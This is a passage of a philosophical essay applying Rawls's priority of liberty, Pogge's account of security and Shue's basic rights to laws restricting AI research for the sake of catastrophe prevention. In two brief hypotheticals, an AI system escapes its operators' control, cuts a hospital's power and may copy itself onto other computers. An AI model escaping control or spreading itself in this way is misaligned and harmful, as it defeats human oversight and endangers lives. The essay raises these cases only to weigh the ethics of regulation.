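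Taylor holds that Rawls, in the arguments he added later, still moves too quickly from the importance of an interest to the strict priority of liberty. Taylor asks why a very small restriction that applied equally to everyone would threaten anyone's self-respect, since it would place nobody below anybody else. A narrow ban on publishing certain AI results could be a restriction of this kind. If Taylor is right, the argument from self-respect gives no reason to rule out such a ban, even when its purpose is economic.

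### From the most extensive system to a fully adequate scheme

To fill the gap about conflicts between liberties, Rawls stopped measuring liberty by its extent. He admitted that his 1971 book had offered two criteria that seemed to conflict, the most extensive system and the interests of the representative equal citizen. He agreed with Hart that the criterion of extent works only in the simplest and least significant cases.

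The "fully adequate scheme" of the new first principle allows citizens the adequate development and the full and informed exercise of both moral powers in what Rawls called the two fundamental cases. The fundamental case for the sense of justice is judging whether society's main institutions and social policies are just. The fundamental case for the conception of the good is deciding how to live over a complete life. Political liberty and freedom of thought serve the first, and liberty of conscience and freedom of association serve the second. The remaining liberties, such as the protections of the rule of law, make these secure. A liberty is more significant the more one of the fundamental cases depends on it.

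Rawls insisted that such a scheme does not maximize anything. Nobody can maximize two powers at once, and it makes no sense to maximize even one. A person does not live better by affirming her beliefs as many times as possible, and Rawls wrote that it would be "madness" to multiply the occasions that call for just action in order to act justly more often. People also have particular aims and attachments, which the powers serve.

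Rawls's 1982 revision changes the argument for restricting liberty to prevent a catastrophe. Under the 1971 wording, a supporter of restrictions could argue that a small loss of liberty now increases the total by preventing an enormous expected loss later. The 1982 wording no longer calls for increasing a total, so the supporter has to argue that citizens will lose a fully adequate scheme of liberties unless the restriction is imposed, and that the restriction will preserve it. For the same reason, an appeal to the vast number of people who might live and be free in the future fails if its point is that more free lives make a larger sum of liberty.

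Uncertainty is harder to handle under this version. Imagine a country whose laws protect every basic liberty but which runs a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each decade. Over an eighty-year life the chance is nearly 8 percent, and it is unclear whether its citizens have a fully adequate scheme of liberties. Rawls spoke of exercising the moral powers "over a complete life", and of adapting the liberties to the social conditions they need to last. Someone who expects the whole system to collapse in ten years therefore has good reason to call it inadequate, whatever liberties its laws protect today. But Rawls's lecture does not specify the level of risk at which a scheme stops being adequate, and a government that treated every remaining risk as a failure would be maximizing security, which the revision does not authorize.

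The change also helps opponents of restrictions. Before it, a supporter could defend each of a long series of small restrictions by showing that it slightly increased the expected total of liberty. Now, if the existing scheme of liberties is adequate and likely to remain so, making it slightly safer is not a sufficient reason to restrict a liberty. But if the danger does threaten the scheme, the supporter need not show that the restriction is the best option available, since Rawls asks only for an adequate scheme.

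### Regulating a liberty and restricting it

Rawls admitted that in 1971 he had failed at crucial points to separate regulations, such as rules of order, from restrictions. He now distinguished them by whether they cut into what he called the central range of a liberty, the part citizens need to develop and use the two moral powers. A regulation leaves this range intact and does not infringe the priority of liberty, while a restriction cuts into it and must be justified by the basic liberties themselves.

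Rawls still set limits on regulations. He said that laws capping spending on election campaigns should not restrict the content of speech, should not place an undue burden on any political group, and should suit their purpose. He did not demand the least restrictive law possible, because nobody can know which law that is. But he thought a regulation becomes unreasonable once people know of another that restricts much less and works equally well.

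Hart had shown that a liberty can be worth less to people when everyone has it without limit. Rawls took up this point by calling the basic liberties self-limiting. People might like a right to use any public place, and public money, to spread their political views. If everyone had that right, nobody could use it effectively, so citizens who want free speech to work would give up this extended right and keep the central protections of speech. The same reasoning could apply to AI research if an unlimited right to publish made research impossible. That is a much narrower claim than saying that unlimited publication is dangerous.

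Rawls also stated more firmly that the basic liberties have "an absolute weight with respect to reasons of public good" and with respect to ideals of human excellence, so neither can justify restricting them. By public good he meant the satisfaction of desires, interests or preferences, as utilitarians understand it. In his view, a government may not deny a group the vote because its members would block policies good for economic growth, or adopt a discriminatory draft in wartime merely because that is the least disruptive way to raise an army.

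Rawls does not allow a basic liberty to be restricted for the public good, so whether he could accept an AI law that restricts one depends on the reason its supporters give. He could not accept the argument that a catastrophe would destroy an enormous amount of happiness, which appeals to the public good, but he could accept the argument that it would end the fully adequate scheme of basic liberties, which appeals to liberty.

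The bar does not apply to laws that leave the basic liberties alone, so ordinary reasons, including the prevention of harm, are enough to justify them. Rawls held that libel against private people receives no special protection, because it has no significance for judging the justice of society's institutions and it wrongs the victim. He also held that the law may punish false information about a product and require labels that warn of dangers, because the right to advertise is not a basic liberty.

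Rawls's revision partly answers Hart. Rawls can accept the laws that Hart listed without claiming that libel or lost privacy is a loss of liberty. But Hart's point still applies inside the central range of a liberty, where preventing harm is not on its own a reason for restriction. The dispute about an AI law therefore becomes largely a dispute about whether the speech it restricts falls inside that range. If a ban covers only instructions for building a dangerous system, its supporters can argue that nobody needs to publish them to judge whether society is just. If they are right, saving lives is reason enough for the ban. If the ban also covers evidence of how dangerous existing systems are, it hides facts that citizens need to judge the laws and companies they live with, and Rawls listed the discussion of such facts among the things that regulation must not touch.

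### Danger and the suppression of speech

Rawls tested his revised view on political speech, and the case he rejected most firmly used reasoning close to the usual argument about catastrophe. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951) the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of leaders of the American Communist Party. It asked whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justified the invasion of free speech needed to avoid the danger. This test permits suppression when *p* × *G* > *L*, where *p* is the probability of the evil, *G* its gravity and *L* the loss of free speech. If the evil is human extinction, *G* is so large that even a very small *p* is enough.

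Rawls objected that this turns a constitutional protection into a maxim for maximizing social advantages. It does not require that the evil be near, and it treats free speech as one value to balance against others. He preferred the Court's later rule in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), under which a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if the speaker aims at imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it.

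He went on to argue that a government may restrict political speech for the sake of liberty only in a constitutional crisis, when democratic institutions cannot work effectively and their emergency procedures cannot operate. The restriction must be the only way to prevent the loss of freedom of thought or other basic liberties. A war or a threat to the state's existence is not enough. The United States held elections in the middle of the Civil War, and Rawls concluded that no American government had ever had grounds to suppress political speech. He imagined a democracy, in rivalry with an autocratic power, debating whether to renounce nuclear weapons unilaterally. Rawls thought people had to be free to discuss the decision because it might be disastrous.

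By this standard, people must be free to argue for building the most powerful AI systems without safeguards, even if persuading the public would greatly raise the risk of catastrophe. Anyone who thinks the risk is high will find this hard to accept. But it does not follow that the government must let anyone build the systems. Rawls argued for protecting the debate over disarmament, but he did not suggest that citizens might dismantle the missiles on their own authority.

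The standard is less convincing for a technical ban that does reach the central range of free speech. Rawls had in mind crises in which institutions break down, but an extinction caused by AI might leave parliaments and courts working normally until the last day. In that case, a government that had to wait for institutions to fail could never act in time. Rawls acknowledged that the demand for an imminent danger may seem "sometimes even suicidal" if one thinks only of maximizing advantages. He replied that free discussion is the constitution's own way of guarding against future dangers. That holds if discussion can lead to effective measures that restrict no basic liberty, such as control of the machines. If it cannot, the relevant standard is Rawls's more general statement, which allows a government to restrict the content of the basic liberties when this is necessary to prevent a greater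 and more significant loss to them. That loss may be indirect, and he did not say that it must be imminent.

The statement reintroduces a comparison of losses, which the move to a fully adequate scheme might seem to have removed. Losses are now compared by how much they affect the two moral powers, which avoids some of the problems with counting that Hart raised. His point that reasonable people may weigh the losses differently still applies, except, again, where one loss is total.

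### Later doubts about which liberties count

Much now depends on whether a liberty is basic and how significant it is, so critics have looked closely at how Rawls decides. He offered a historical method, which collects the liberties that successful democracies have protected, and an analytical one, which asks what liberties the two moral powers require. *What Are Basic Liberties?*, an essay on the analytical method, interprets Rawls as holding that a liberty is basic only if it is necessary for the adequate development and full exercise of the moral powers in at least one of the fundamental cases.

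The essay objects that requiring a liberty to be necessary for using the powers is too strict. This would leave out some forms of freedom of movement and the freedom to make and enjoy political satire, which Rawls surely wanted to protect, since citizens could probably judge their institutions without satire. Requiring only that a liberty enable people to use the powers would be too weak. The essay replaces necessity with a condition about probability, and adds that a liberty also counts as basic if restricting it for reasons other than balancing the liberties would breach Rawls's principle of legitimacy. That principle allows a government to use its power only in ways that fit a constitution all citizens can reasonably be expected to accept.

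The choice of test affects whether a ban on publishing the designs of new AI systems restricts a basic liberty. Under the strict test it probably does not, because hardly anyone needs to publish such a design to have a sense of justice or a plan of life. Under a looser test it might, because citizens are more likely to be able to understand and judge a technology that affects them all if researchers can exchange results freely. Loosening the test to protect satire may therefore also give dangerous instructions a stronger claim to protection.

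Nickel criticizes the fundamental cases themselves. He finds the case concerning the sense of justice too narrow, since it covers only the institutions and policies of a citizen's own society. Debate about foreign policy, the environment or grave injustice abroad would count as less significant than debate about justice at home, which he finds implausible. Much debate about AI catastrophe would also count as less significant, because the danger may come from a laboratory in another country and the remedy may be a treaty. The case concerning the conception of the good is too broad, since it covers the whole of a person's life and so excludes almost nothing. Nickel would give most weight to choices that shape most of a person's other choices, such as the choice of a partner, an occupation or a religion.

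He also doubts that there are only two moral powers. Rawls derived them from the idea of social cooperation for mutual benefit, but there would be few benefits to share if nobody worked. Nickel therefore proposes the capacity for productive work as a third power and notes that it would strengthen economic liberties in conflicts with other rights. This change would help AI developers. If owning the means of production is not on the list of basic liberties, a rule closing a line of research to private companies raises no question of basic liberty. With the third power added, the same rule might interfere with a capacity that the first principle protects.

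Nickel's remaining objection has the opposite bearing on catastrophe. Some rights, such as security against violence, matter because they support an extremely wide range of activities. A test that looks only at a few central uses of the moral powers does not capture this breadth. Fear of attack can keep a man from voting, but also from going to work or visiting his friends, and Rawls's measure of significance covers only part of what he loses.

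## Whether life and the integrity of the person are basic liberties

Nickel's point about violence depends on Rawls's list of basic liberties including safety from violence. Rawls never listed a right to life, but he did list freedom of the person, which he later described as including protection from attack. If that freedom includes this protection, a government that restricts AI research to stop people from killing others is protecting a basic liberty, and its supporters don't have to argue that killing people deprives them of freedom of speech.

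### What Rawls wrote about life and the body

| Year | Text | What Rawls wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | *A Theory of Justice* | "Freedom of the person", without saying what it covers |
| 1974 | "Reply to Alexander and Musgrave" | Freedom of the person includes freedom from psychological oppression and physical assault |
| 1982 | *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* | The freedoms specified by "the liberty and integrity of the person" |
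| 1993 | *Political Liberalism* | The 1982 phrase again; a principle about basic needs that may rank above the liberties; a footnote treating respect for human life as a political value |
| 1999 | *A Theory of Justice*, revised edition | Freedom from psychological oppression, physical assault and dismemberment, under the name "integrity of the person" |
| 1999 | *The Law of Peoples* | A right to life, among the human rights that all decent societies respect |

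The 1974 wording comes from Rawls's reply to two economists who had criticized his book. Thomas Pogge, a philosopher who studied under Rawls, quotes it in *Three Problems with Contractarian-Consequentialist Ways of Assessing Social Institutions* (1995). So the fuller wording of the revised edition was not a late change of mind. Rawls made the changes in that edition while preparing the German and French translations.

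*Basic liberties* (2014), an entry in a reference work on Rawls, compiles the liberties that appear on at least one of his lists, and life is not among them. Freedom from assault comes closest, but assault is something one person does to another. Pogge, in *John Rawls his Life and Theory of Justice*, describes the same freedom more broadly, as covering physical injury and abuse. If a loose roof tile falls on a woman, she is injured but not assaulted, so she loses no basic liberty on Rawls's wording, though she might on Pogge's.

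In *The Law of Peoples*, his book on international justice, Rawls explained the right to life as a right to the means of subsistence and to security, and he required even non-liberal societies to respect it. It would be strange if a liberal democracy owed its citizens less. But he listed the right to liberty separately, which suggests that he thought of life and liberty as different things. He also used these human rights to decide when one state may interfere in another, whereas the priority rule governs what a state may do to its own citizens' liberties. The book is good evidence that Rawls thought every state must protect life, but it does not settle whether a state may restrict free speech to do so.

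A supporter of restrictions can offer three arguments that Rawls's theory protects life: protection from attack is itself a basic liberty, people must be alive to use any liberty, and natural duties protect life independently of the priority rule. Three hypothetical deaths help show how far each argument extends. Anna's neighbour murders her with the help of an AI system. Ben dies when an AI system that has escaped its operators' control cuts off the power to his hospital. Clara dies because an unforeseeable fault made an AI system recommend the wrong dose of a drug.

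### Protection from attack as a basic liberty

Rawls's writings support the claim that Anna has lost a basic liberty. Her neighbour assaulted her, and from 1974 on Rawls counted freedom from assault as part of freedom of the person. Even in 1971 he defended his law against firearms on the ground that "the risks to their liberty on any other course would be worse". Those risks came from armed bands. Pogge takes the gain from that law to be physical safety, so he reads Rawls as already counting safety from violence as a gain in liberty.

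Pogge adds that Rawls judged a liberty by its extent, meaning what the law guarantees, and by its security, meaning how well the state protects it in practice. A country that guarantees freedom of worship but lets thugs beat up worshippers unpunished fails Rawls's first principle, even if no official has touched anyone. By the same reasoning, a state that leaves AI systems open to anyone who wants to plan a murder makes its citizens' freedom from assault less secure, and a state that closes this gap by law acts for the sake of liberty.

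It is hard to say how much weight the integrity of the person carries. Rawls classed it as a "supporting" liberty, which matters because the other basic liberties need it. But people can use those other liberties, and develop both moral powers, in a country with some murders. McLeod and Tanyi make a related point about political rights in *The basic liberties*, noting that people may develop the moral powers to a high degree under governments that deny equal liberties, such as Britain before universal suffrage and present-day Cuba. They therefore read Rawls as asking which liberties a society needs to keep its institutions and laws from hindering any capable citizen's use of these powers. A police force that ignores murders in poor districts is a hindrance of this kind, but a single murder that the police try to prevent is not.

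Rawls attributed to citizens a third fundamental interest besides the two in their moral powers, an interest in succeeding at the life they have chosen, but he left it out when he ranked the liberties. Pogge thinks that including it would strengthen the claim to be free from injury and torture, because these can ruin a life without damaging anyone's capacity to judge or choose. He also recognises that legislators who counted such interests would have to favour some ways of life over others, which might be why Rawls left the third interest out. For example, animal sacrifice matters a great deal to followers of the Santeria religion and very little to most other people.

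Staying alive raises hardly any of this trouble, since nearly every way of life requires it. But nearly every way of life also requires money, and Rawls did not want money to compete with the liberties. Someone who counts the third interest in order to protect safety therefore needs a reason not to protect money in the same way.

Pogge also questions the representative citizen's role in the firearms case, because citizens do not face equal dangers. A family living among members of a hostile sect gains much more from the law than most people. A man with a large estate runs a greater risk of wrongful conviction, because someone can easily hide a gun there without his knowledge. Rawls might have thought such differences too small or unpredictable to matter, or irrelevant because people choose where they live and what they own. He might also have feared that interested parties would abuse a rule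 that took account of these differences. A law against dangerous AI research would also impose unequal burdens, since researchers would bear most of the risk of wrongful punishment. But if the danger is extinction, everyone stands to lose equally, so only the burdens are unequal.

### Whether a machine can violate a liberty

Rawls defined a liberty partly by the duty of other people not to interfere. Ben's killer is a machine, and a machine that has no duties cannot break one. A tiger that kills a man does not violate his rights either, although the keeper who left the cage open may have. On this comparison Ben's liberty was at stake because of what the people who built and ran the system did or failed to do. "Assault" is a strained word for their carelessness, but a law that makes them keep the system under control protects Ben from other people's conduct in much the same way as a law about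 keeping tigers. (An AI system with a sense of justice of its own might owe Ben duties directly. The supporter of restrictions does not need to decide whether such a system could exist.)

Pogge's account of security allows a broader answer, although his two statements of it differ. He first describes security as protection against interference by officials and private citizens. Later he counts wars, epidemics and natural catastrophes among the things that undermine the security of basic liberties. If an epidemic can do this, so can an AI system that nobody controls, whether or not anyone was careless. His example of a permissible response is a mandatory quarantine. This example supports the broader answer less than it first seems to, because a quarantine restrains people who might infect others, so the law still protects citizens from one another.

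There is a deeper argument that the source of a danger is irrelevant. The parties in the original position choose rules for their own protection, so, as Pogge explains, they would care only how bad and how likely a harm was, not whether it came from a law, the uncoordinated conduct of many people or crime. If so, they would have no reason to distinguish Anna's death from Ben's or Clara's. But they would also have no reason to distinguish murder from cancer, and Rawls did not put medical care on the list of liberties. He left it to legislators, who know how common each illness is and what treatment costs. His list of liberties therefore depends on the source of a harm, even though his method of choosing principles favours ignoring it.

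This uncertainty affects some restrictions much more than others. Before a dangerous system exists, a law can target the people who might build it, and their duty to others is enough to bring the law under the rule. After a system has escaped, a government might want to search the computers of millions of people who had nothing to do with it, in case it has copied itself there. These people have attacked nobody and have not been careless, so the government can justify the searches as protecting the integrity of the person only by relying on the broader view that a machine can make a liberty less secure.

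Clara's death is the hardest to count as a loss of basic liberty. Nobody assaulted her or neglected a duty to her, so her freedom from assault was intact when she died. This seldom matters in practice, because a hospital's freedom to use whatever software it likes is not a basic liberty, and a government can require tests of medical software for ordinary health reasons.

### Life as a condition of using any liberty

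The argument from the moral powers needs only the premise that the dead can use neither power, so it does not rely on the idea of attack. Porter and Gibbons include that premise in their definition of existential risk in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*.

The basic-needs principle would give this argument very high priority. In *Political Liberalism* Rawls wrote that a principle requiring society to meet citizens' basic needs "may easily" come before the first principle of justice. Society would have to meet these needs at least so far as is necessary for people to understand their liberties and use them fruitfully. Rawls accepted, then, that something other than liberty can come before liberty. Being alive is surely necessary for using one's liberties, so a supporter of restrictions can argue that saving lives ranks above freedom of speech and that the priority rule does not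 forbid the restrictions.

The reason for adding the principle strengthens the argument. Without the principle, according to Pogge, Rawls's ranking seemed to imply that a society where some people starve but everyone has the full set of liberties is more just than one where everyone is comfortable but some people are not allowed to own a newspaper. Many of Rawls's readers found this implausible. Someone who agrees may ask why preventing death by hunger should take priority over the freedom to own a newspaper when preventing death by poison does not.

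What Rawls meant by needs is less clear. Pogge takes him to mean socioeconomic needs such as food, clothing, shelter and basic education, and notes that Rawls set the level by what a person requires to take part in social and political life as a citizen. Safety from murder is not a need of this kind. But Rawls referred his readers to a fuller statement of the principle by the philosopher Rodney Peffer, who put rights to security beside rights to subsistence. Rawls said that he agreed with most of Peffer's statement, which makes it reasonable, though not certain, that the principle covers safety from attack. (Henry Shue had argued in 1980 that nobody can enjoy any right without physical security.)

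One objection is that the argument proves too much. It treats all three deaths alike, since Anna, Ben and Clara are equally unable to vote. Suppose a government could prevent more deaths like Clara's by reading every patient's letters to his doctor, his priest and his lawyer. If saving lives ranks strictly above the liberties, the government may read them, however much privacy is lost for each life saved. The same reasoning would permit compulsory exercise. A restriction justified "for the sake of liberty" must at least save more liberty than it takes, but one justified by a higher-ranking principle need not.

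A defender can reply that Rawls intended a guaranteed minimum. A society can fully satisfy the principle for food by making sure that everyone has enough to eat, but it cannot make sure that nobody dies young. The principle is therefore better suited to dangers that would leave most citizens without what they need than to dangers that kill a few people each year in a country where most are safe. Extinction is the clearest case of the first kind of danger, and Clara's death is not close to it.

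Pogge would change the ranking instead. He thinks it more reasonable to rank basic needs equally with basic liberties, by expanding the first principle to cover the minimum people need to take part in society as citizens. He finds some support in passages where Rawls treats both as constitutional essentials, and notes that the change would bring the theory closer to United Nations human rights documents. A supporter of AI restrictions could then still appeal to the lives at stake, but would have to weigh them against the liberties lost. That seems the more defensible form of the argument, because it avoids both a starving society with a free press and a government that reads everyone's letters.

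### Natural duties and the value of human life

Rawls could also protect life without calling it a liberty or a need. Besides the duty not to harm the innocent, his natural duties include a duty to help someone in danger when one can do so without excessive risk or loss to oneself. Pogge shows how a hypothetical agreement could support this duty to help. Before anyone knows who will need help, everyone would benefit from a rule that people must help whenever the benefit greatly outweighs the burden, so everyone would have agreed to it.

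This argument gives the most natural account of what was wrong with Anna's murder. Her neighbour broke a duty he owed her, and no basic liberty ever included permission to break it. The operators of the system that killed Ben had a similar duty not to endanger others. Nobody wronged Clara, but the duty to help the vulnerable still gives her hospital a reason to check its software's advice.

The argument has trouble when the law restrains someone other than the killer. Suppose the neighbour's AI system relied on a chemistry paper that a scientist had published for good reasons. A law against murder restricts no basic liberty, but a law against publishing the paper might, and the scientist has harmed nobody. In his 1982 lecture, Rawls wrote that a government may limit a basic liberty "solely" for the sake of other basic liberties, which leaves no room for natural duties as a separate reason.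 Hart had also objected that the duties binding individuals do not settle what institutions may do. Most AI laws that raise the question restrain people like the scientist.

Rawls's footnote on abortion in *Political Liberalism* provides some help here. He considered three political values, meaning values that citizens of different faiths can all appeal to when they argue about basic political questions. They were due respect for human life, the orderly reproduction of political society over time, and the equality of women as citizens. He thought that any reasonable balance among them would give a woman a qualified right to end a pregnancy in the first three months, because at that stage the equality of women overrides the other two. (He later explained that he had meant the passage as an illustration, not as an argument for that right.)

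In this example Rawls let values that are not on the list of liberties help decide how far a liberty extends. A legislature could do the same when it decides whether freedom of speech covers instructions for killing large numbers of people. Respect for human life would be a reason to exclude them, and so would the orderly reproduction of political society, which extinction would end. But respect for life does not always win, and in the footnote it lost. The liberty to end a pregnancy also belongs, as Pogge classifies it, under the freedom and integrity of the person. So in the one place where Rawls weighed respect for human life against a particular liberty, the integrity of the person supported the liberty.

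### The inflation objection

If bodily security is a basic liberty, the first principle may become impossible for any society to satisfy. A government would have to keep hiring police officers before it opened another school, since each new officer would make somebody slightly safer. Rawls gave a related warning that enlarging the list of basic liberties could weaken the protection of the most essential ones and bring back, within the list, the unguided balancing that the priority of liberty was supposed to prevent.

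Pogge observes that no society can fully protect its citizens against death from crime or traffic offences. Rawls could respond by dropping safety from the list of basic liberties, or by requiring only laws on paper, however badly the state enforced them. At the other extreme, he could require the greatest possible security, even if this used up all spending on the arts, travel, food and clothing. Pogge thinks both extremes are absurd and concludes that Rawls must have meant a threshold, a definite level of security that a society can comfortably provide for everybody. Improvements in security come before everything governed by the second principle until society reaches this threshold, at which point the first principle is satisfied and justice requires no further gain.

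The threshold has to hold for each group of citizens. A country that is safe on average does not satisfy the first principle if its police fail to protect women, a minority or the people of one neighbourhood.

A threshold stops the inflation but creates a sudden jump. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold for murder is a yearly risk of 1 in 50,000. If the risk is 1 in 49,000, the government must reduce it before spending anything on schools that it could spend on police. At 1 in 51,000, the government has no reason of justice to save another life by spending more on police. Pogge finds this difference absurd too, but sees that the first principle's priority would be indefensible without a threshold. In a note to his 1995 article, he suggests softening the jump. A society would still have a reason to improve security beyond the threshold, but would balance it against opportunity and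 wealth.

Pogge also suggests in the article that the threshold should use probabilities based on how often things happen. That works for murder but not for extinction, which has no observed frequency. A government would have to use experts' estimates, and a small change in a disputed estimate could move the country across the threshold.

In the article, Pogge used accident statistics from the early 1990s to calculate that an American had about 1 chance in 400 of being killed by drunk driving over seventy years. Most Americans did not think that this deprived them of a basic liberty. If a country runs a 1 percent risk of AI catastrophe each decade, a citizen's chance of dying in one over seventy years is nearly 7 percent, about 27 times as high. A person who accepted that estimate could consistently hold that the country provides enough security against drunk drivers and far too little against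 AI. If the AI risk were one in 10,000 per decade, it would be less than a third of the drunk-driving risk over seventy years, and the same person would need some other reason to treat it as an emergency.

This comparison counts only the danger to the individual. A citizen who also cares about her society continuing may reasonably want a lower threshold for extinction than for road deaths. Her reason would then be something like the orderly reproduction of political society rather than the integrity of the person.

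### Harsh policing

Strict priority over wealth is only part of the inflation problem. Rawls's rule allows a government to restrict one basic liberty for the sake of another, so if safety from attack counts as a basic liberty, the government may restrict the others to protect it. It might convict people on weaker evidence to put more murderers in prison. Pogge considers this possibility in his 1995 article, where he imagines a state that executes more murderers, more quickly, and on a lower standard of proof. The state will execute more innocent people, but a person who thinks only of her own chances may accept a small risk of wrongful execution in return for a larger fall in her risk of being murdered.

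Pogge's example of drunk driving is deliberately shocking. He took the lowest available estimate, that 10,000 fewer Americans would die each year if nobody drove drunk. If the threat of execution deterred nearly all drunk drivers and the state executed 500 a year (an invented number), everyone's risk of an early death would fall, even if we count the execution of a guilty driver as just as bad as the death of his victim. Pogge does not support such a law, though he favours considerably tougher punishment for grave and repeated offences. He uses the example to show what follows when we judge institutions only by how prudent people would expect to fare under them. A lecturer at Pomona College concluded from the article that Rawls's theory comes close to utilitarianism.

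Rawls could reply that he accepted the law against firearms only if the penalties were not too severe. Pogge asks where this limit comes from, since the danger in that case was civil war. If citizens care only about their total risk, they should accept whatever penalty makes them safest.

Another reply is that the rights of suspects are basic liberties too, and that ordinary crime rates do not push anyone's security below the threshold, so the state has no ground for cutting back those rights. Pogge answers that the parties must decide where the threshold lies and how much proof a court needs, and that they cannot do so without trading the risk of wrongful conviction against the risk of crime. That seems right, but the reply still implies that once a society has fixed both standards, its government cannot lower the standard of proof whenever it sees a further gain in safety.

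Pogge also shows how the rule can become more permissive. Rawls required an unequal restriction to be acceptable to those with less liberty. Pogge notes that Rawls did not ask whether restricting an intolerant sect would benefit the sect, and that drafting some men to fight overseas or confining a few people in an epidemic rarely improves the liberties of the people the state selects. He therefore proposes reading the rule as requiring a society to make the least adequate set of liberties that any citizen has as adequate as possible. A government could then monitor AI researchers without showing that monitoring makes them freer.

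But if we count someone who has been killed as having the least adequate set of liberties, this reading could justify putting everybody under permanent surveillance to prevent a single murder. To avoid that, we have to compare the risks people face beforehand instead of what happens to particular victims. When Pogge discusses quarantine, he raises both this choice and the question of whether the size of each group matters, but he leaves them open. Group size doesn't matter in the case of extinction, because the group includes everyone.

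Against harsh policing, he himself argues that politicians who are allowed to restrict liberty whenever they think this will protect it will do so too much and too often, through dishonesty or self-deception. He gives recent antiterror laws as examples. He concludes that the parties would limit the government's authority so that the dangers it prevents exceed the dangers it creates by as much as possible. Antiterror laws are a useful comparison with AI because much of the evidence may be secret in both cases.

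Pogge's other reply is that citizens are more responsible for brutality they authorize than for brutality they fail to prevent. It is generally wrong to kill two innocent people to save three, and he thinks it is similarly unjust to design institutions that harm some innocents to save a slightly larger number. He accepts that any system of criminal law will sometimes punish the innocent. But he thinks a loss of liberty imposed by the state should count for more than an equal loss from another source, so the state may impose a loss only to prevent a considerably larger one.

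Pogge gives no figure for the extra weight on losses the state imposes, so call it *k*. Let *r* be the reduction in a citizen's chance of losing all her liberties, and *c* the share of her liberties that the restriction takes. The restriction is justified only if *r* > *k* × *c*. The ban discussed earlier cuts the chance of catastrophe from 5 percent to 3 percent, so *r* is 0.02. With *k* at 1, the limit on *c* is still about 2 percent. With *k* at 5, it falls to 0.4 percent. The shopkeeper who put the loss at a tenth of a percent would still accept the ban, but a programme that read every citizen's correspondence would probably not be justified.

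But no finite *k* rules out the worst measures. If interrogators could remove a 30 percent chance of extinction by torturing one suspect, the inequality would allow it at almost any plausible weight. Anyone who thinks the torture would still be wrong must hold that a state may never do certain things to a person's body, whatever harm that would prevent. Rawls's rule contains no such prohibition, because it lets a state restrict basic liberties for the sake of liberty, and the integrity of the person is one of them.

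## Theories of a right to security, from Shue in 1980 to Lazarus in 2015

Rawls protected people from attack by including the integrity of the person in a list of liberties, where it must be weighed against the others. Some human rights theorists give security a higher place, arguing that nobody can enjoy any right without it, so a government that protects its citizens' lives protects all their rights. If they are right, supporters of AI restrictions have the link between life and liberty that Rawls's texts only partly supply. But the argument also appeals to governments that want fewer limits on their power, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about how much it justifies.

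### Shue's basic rights

The American philosopher Henry Shue set out the argument in *Basic Rights* (1980), a book about human rights in American foreign policy. In his account, a moral right gives someone a rational basis for a justified demand that society guarantee her actual enjoyment of something, such as food or freedom of worship, against standard threats. Shue arrived at these features by studying particular rights, and he allowed that some rights may lack one of them.

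The guarantee separates having a right from being lucky. Suppose a woman walks to church every Sunday through a district where gangs attack worshippers and the police do nothing. Nobody has attacked her yet, but she does not enjoy a right to worship, because nobody would stop the gangs if they did attack her.

For Shue, a right is basic if people have to enjoy it in order to enjoy any other right, even if it is not the most satisfying right to have. In his opening chapter, *Security and Subsistence*, he argues that a right against murder, torture, mayhem, rape and assault is basic. Anyone, official or criminal, who can credibly threaten a person with these whenever she tries to vote or pray can stop her, whatever the law says. So a society that claims to guarantee any right has to guarantee physical security as part of it. He argues that a right to subsistence, which includes clean air and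 water, enough food, clothing and shelter, and some preventive health care, is basic for a similar reason.

Shue concluded that giving up a basic right to gain another right is self-defeating. If a country repealed its laws against violent threats so that everyone could speak more freely, its citizens would not enjoy the extra freedom, because anyone who disliked what they said could frighten them into silence. A society may sacrifice a non-basic right to secure a basic one if it has to, but not the reverse. A supporter of AI restrictions could say that a country makes the same mistake if it leaves all publication unrestricted and so exposes everyone to extinction.

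However, Shue also counted some liberties as basic, including political participation and freedom of physical movement. A kind dictator might keep all his subjects safe and well fed. But they could do nothing if he changed his mind or a crueller man succeeded him, so they would have safety without a right to it. The argument from self-defeat therefore also rules out trading these liberties for security. If an emergency government suspended elections for ten years to keep dangerous AI systems under control, its citizens might well be safer. But they would depend on the goodwill of the officials who ran the controls, and could not remove them if they began to use the systems for themselves.

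Shue did not give every liberty this protection. *El derecho a la seguridad en tiempos iliberales* (Lazarus, 2025) quotes him as writing that the dependence is not completely symmetrical. People need security and subsistence to enjoy any liberty, but need only some liberties to enjoy security and subsistence. For example, citizens could probably hold a government to account without being free to stage religious processions. Shue's ranking might let the government ban processions if security required it, though Rawls put liberty of conscience among the most protected liberties.

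### What Shue's argument adds to Rawls's rule

Shue's argument avoids the question of whether being killed is a loss of liberty. If guaranteeing the vote includes keeping voters safe, then a law that keeps them alive protects the vote. The law's supporters can then say they are acting for the sake of liberty, without relying on the basic-needs principle.

Shue's argument about security concerns threats that someone uses to stop a person from exercising a right. It fits permanent tyranny best, because a small group in control of powerful AI systems could threaten a whole population in this way. It fits extinction less well, because a system that killed everyone would not be punishing them for voting, and people would vote and worship freely until they died. Extinction is closer to his argument about subsistence, because hunger makes people unable to use their rights whether or not anyone intends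 it.

Shue also attached three duties to a basic right: to avoid depriving people of it, to protect them from others who would, and to aid those who have already lost it. When a state fails to prevent a murder, it can still support the victim's family and try the killer, and the society that guarantees everyone's rights survives. After extinction there would be nobody to aid and no society to guarantee rights. The duties to avoid and to protect would have to be enough, which is a good reason to take them more seriously with extinction risks than with ordinary crime.

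Shue gives governments too much power over the liberties he does not count as basic. Some further restriction will nearly always make people a little safer, so a government could restrict the non-basic rights one after another. The only limit in Shue's theory is that society has to guarantee security against standard threats, not against every threat.

Shue's protection for participation and movement is also weaker than it seems. The argument from self-defeat shows that a society cannot abandon a basic right and keep the others, but not that it can never restrict even a small part of one. A two-week curfew, for example, restricts movement without making every other right impossible to enjoy. Shue wrote in a note to the book that enjoying the basic rights is all or nothing, since each is necessary to the others. Taken literally, this means that a country falling slightly short on one would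 have no rights at all, which is hard to believe.

### Whether people can enjoy rights without security

In the same note, Shue credits an objection to the philosopher Mark Wicclair. Suppose a society protects everyone from torture but does nothing for people who cannot feed themselves. On Shue's view, nobody there enjoys the right not to be tortured, yet it seems that they do. One possible answer is that a starving man might accept a beating from a rich sadist in return for food, so his protection from torture would depend on his finding a meal elsewhere.

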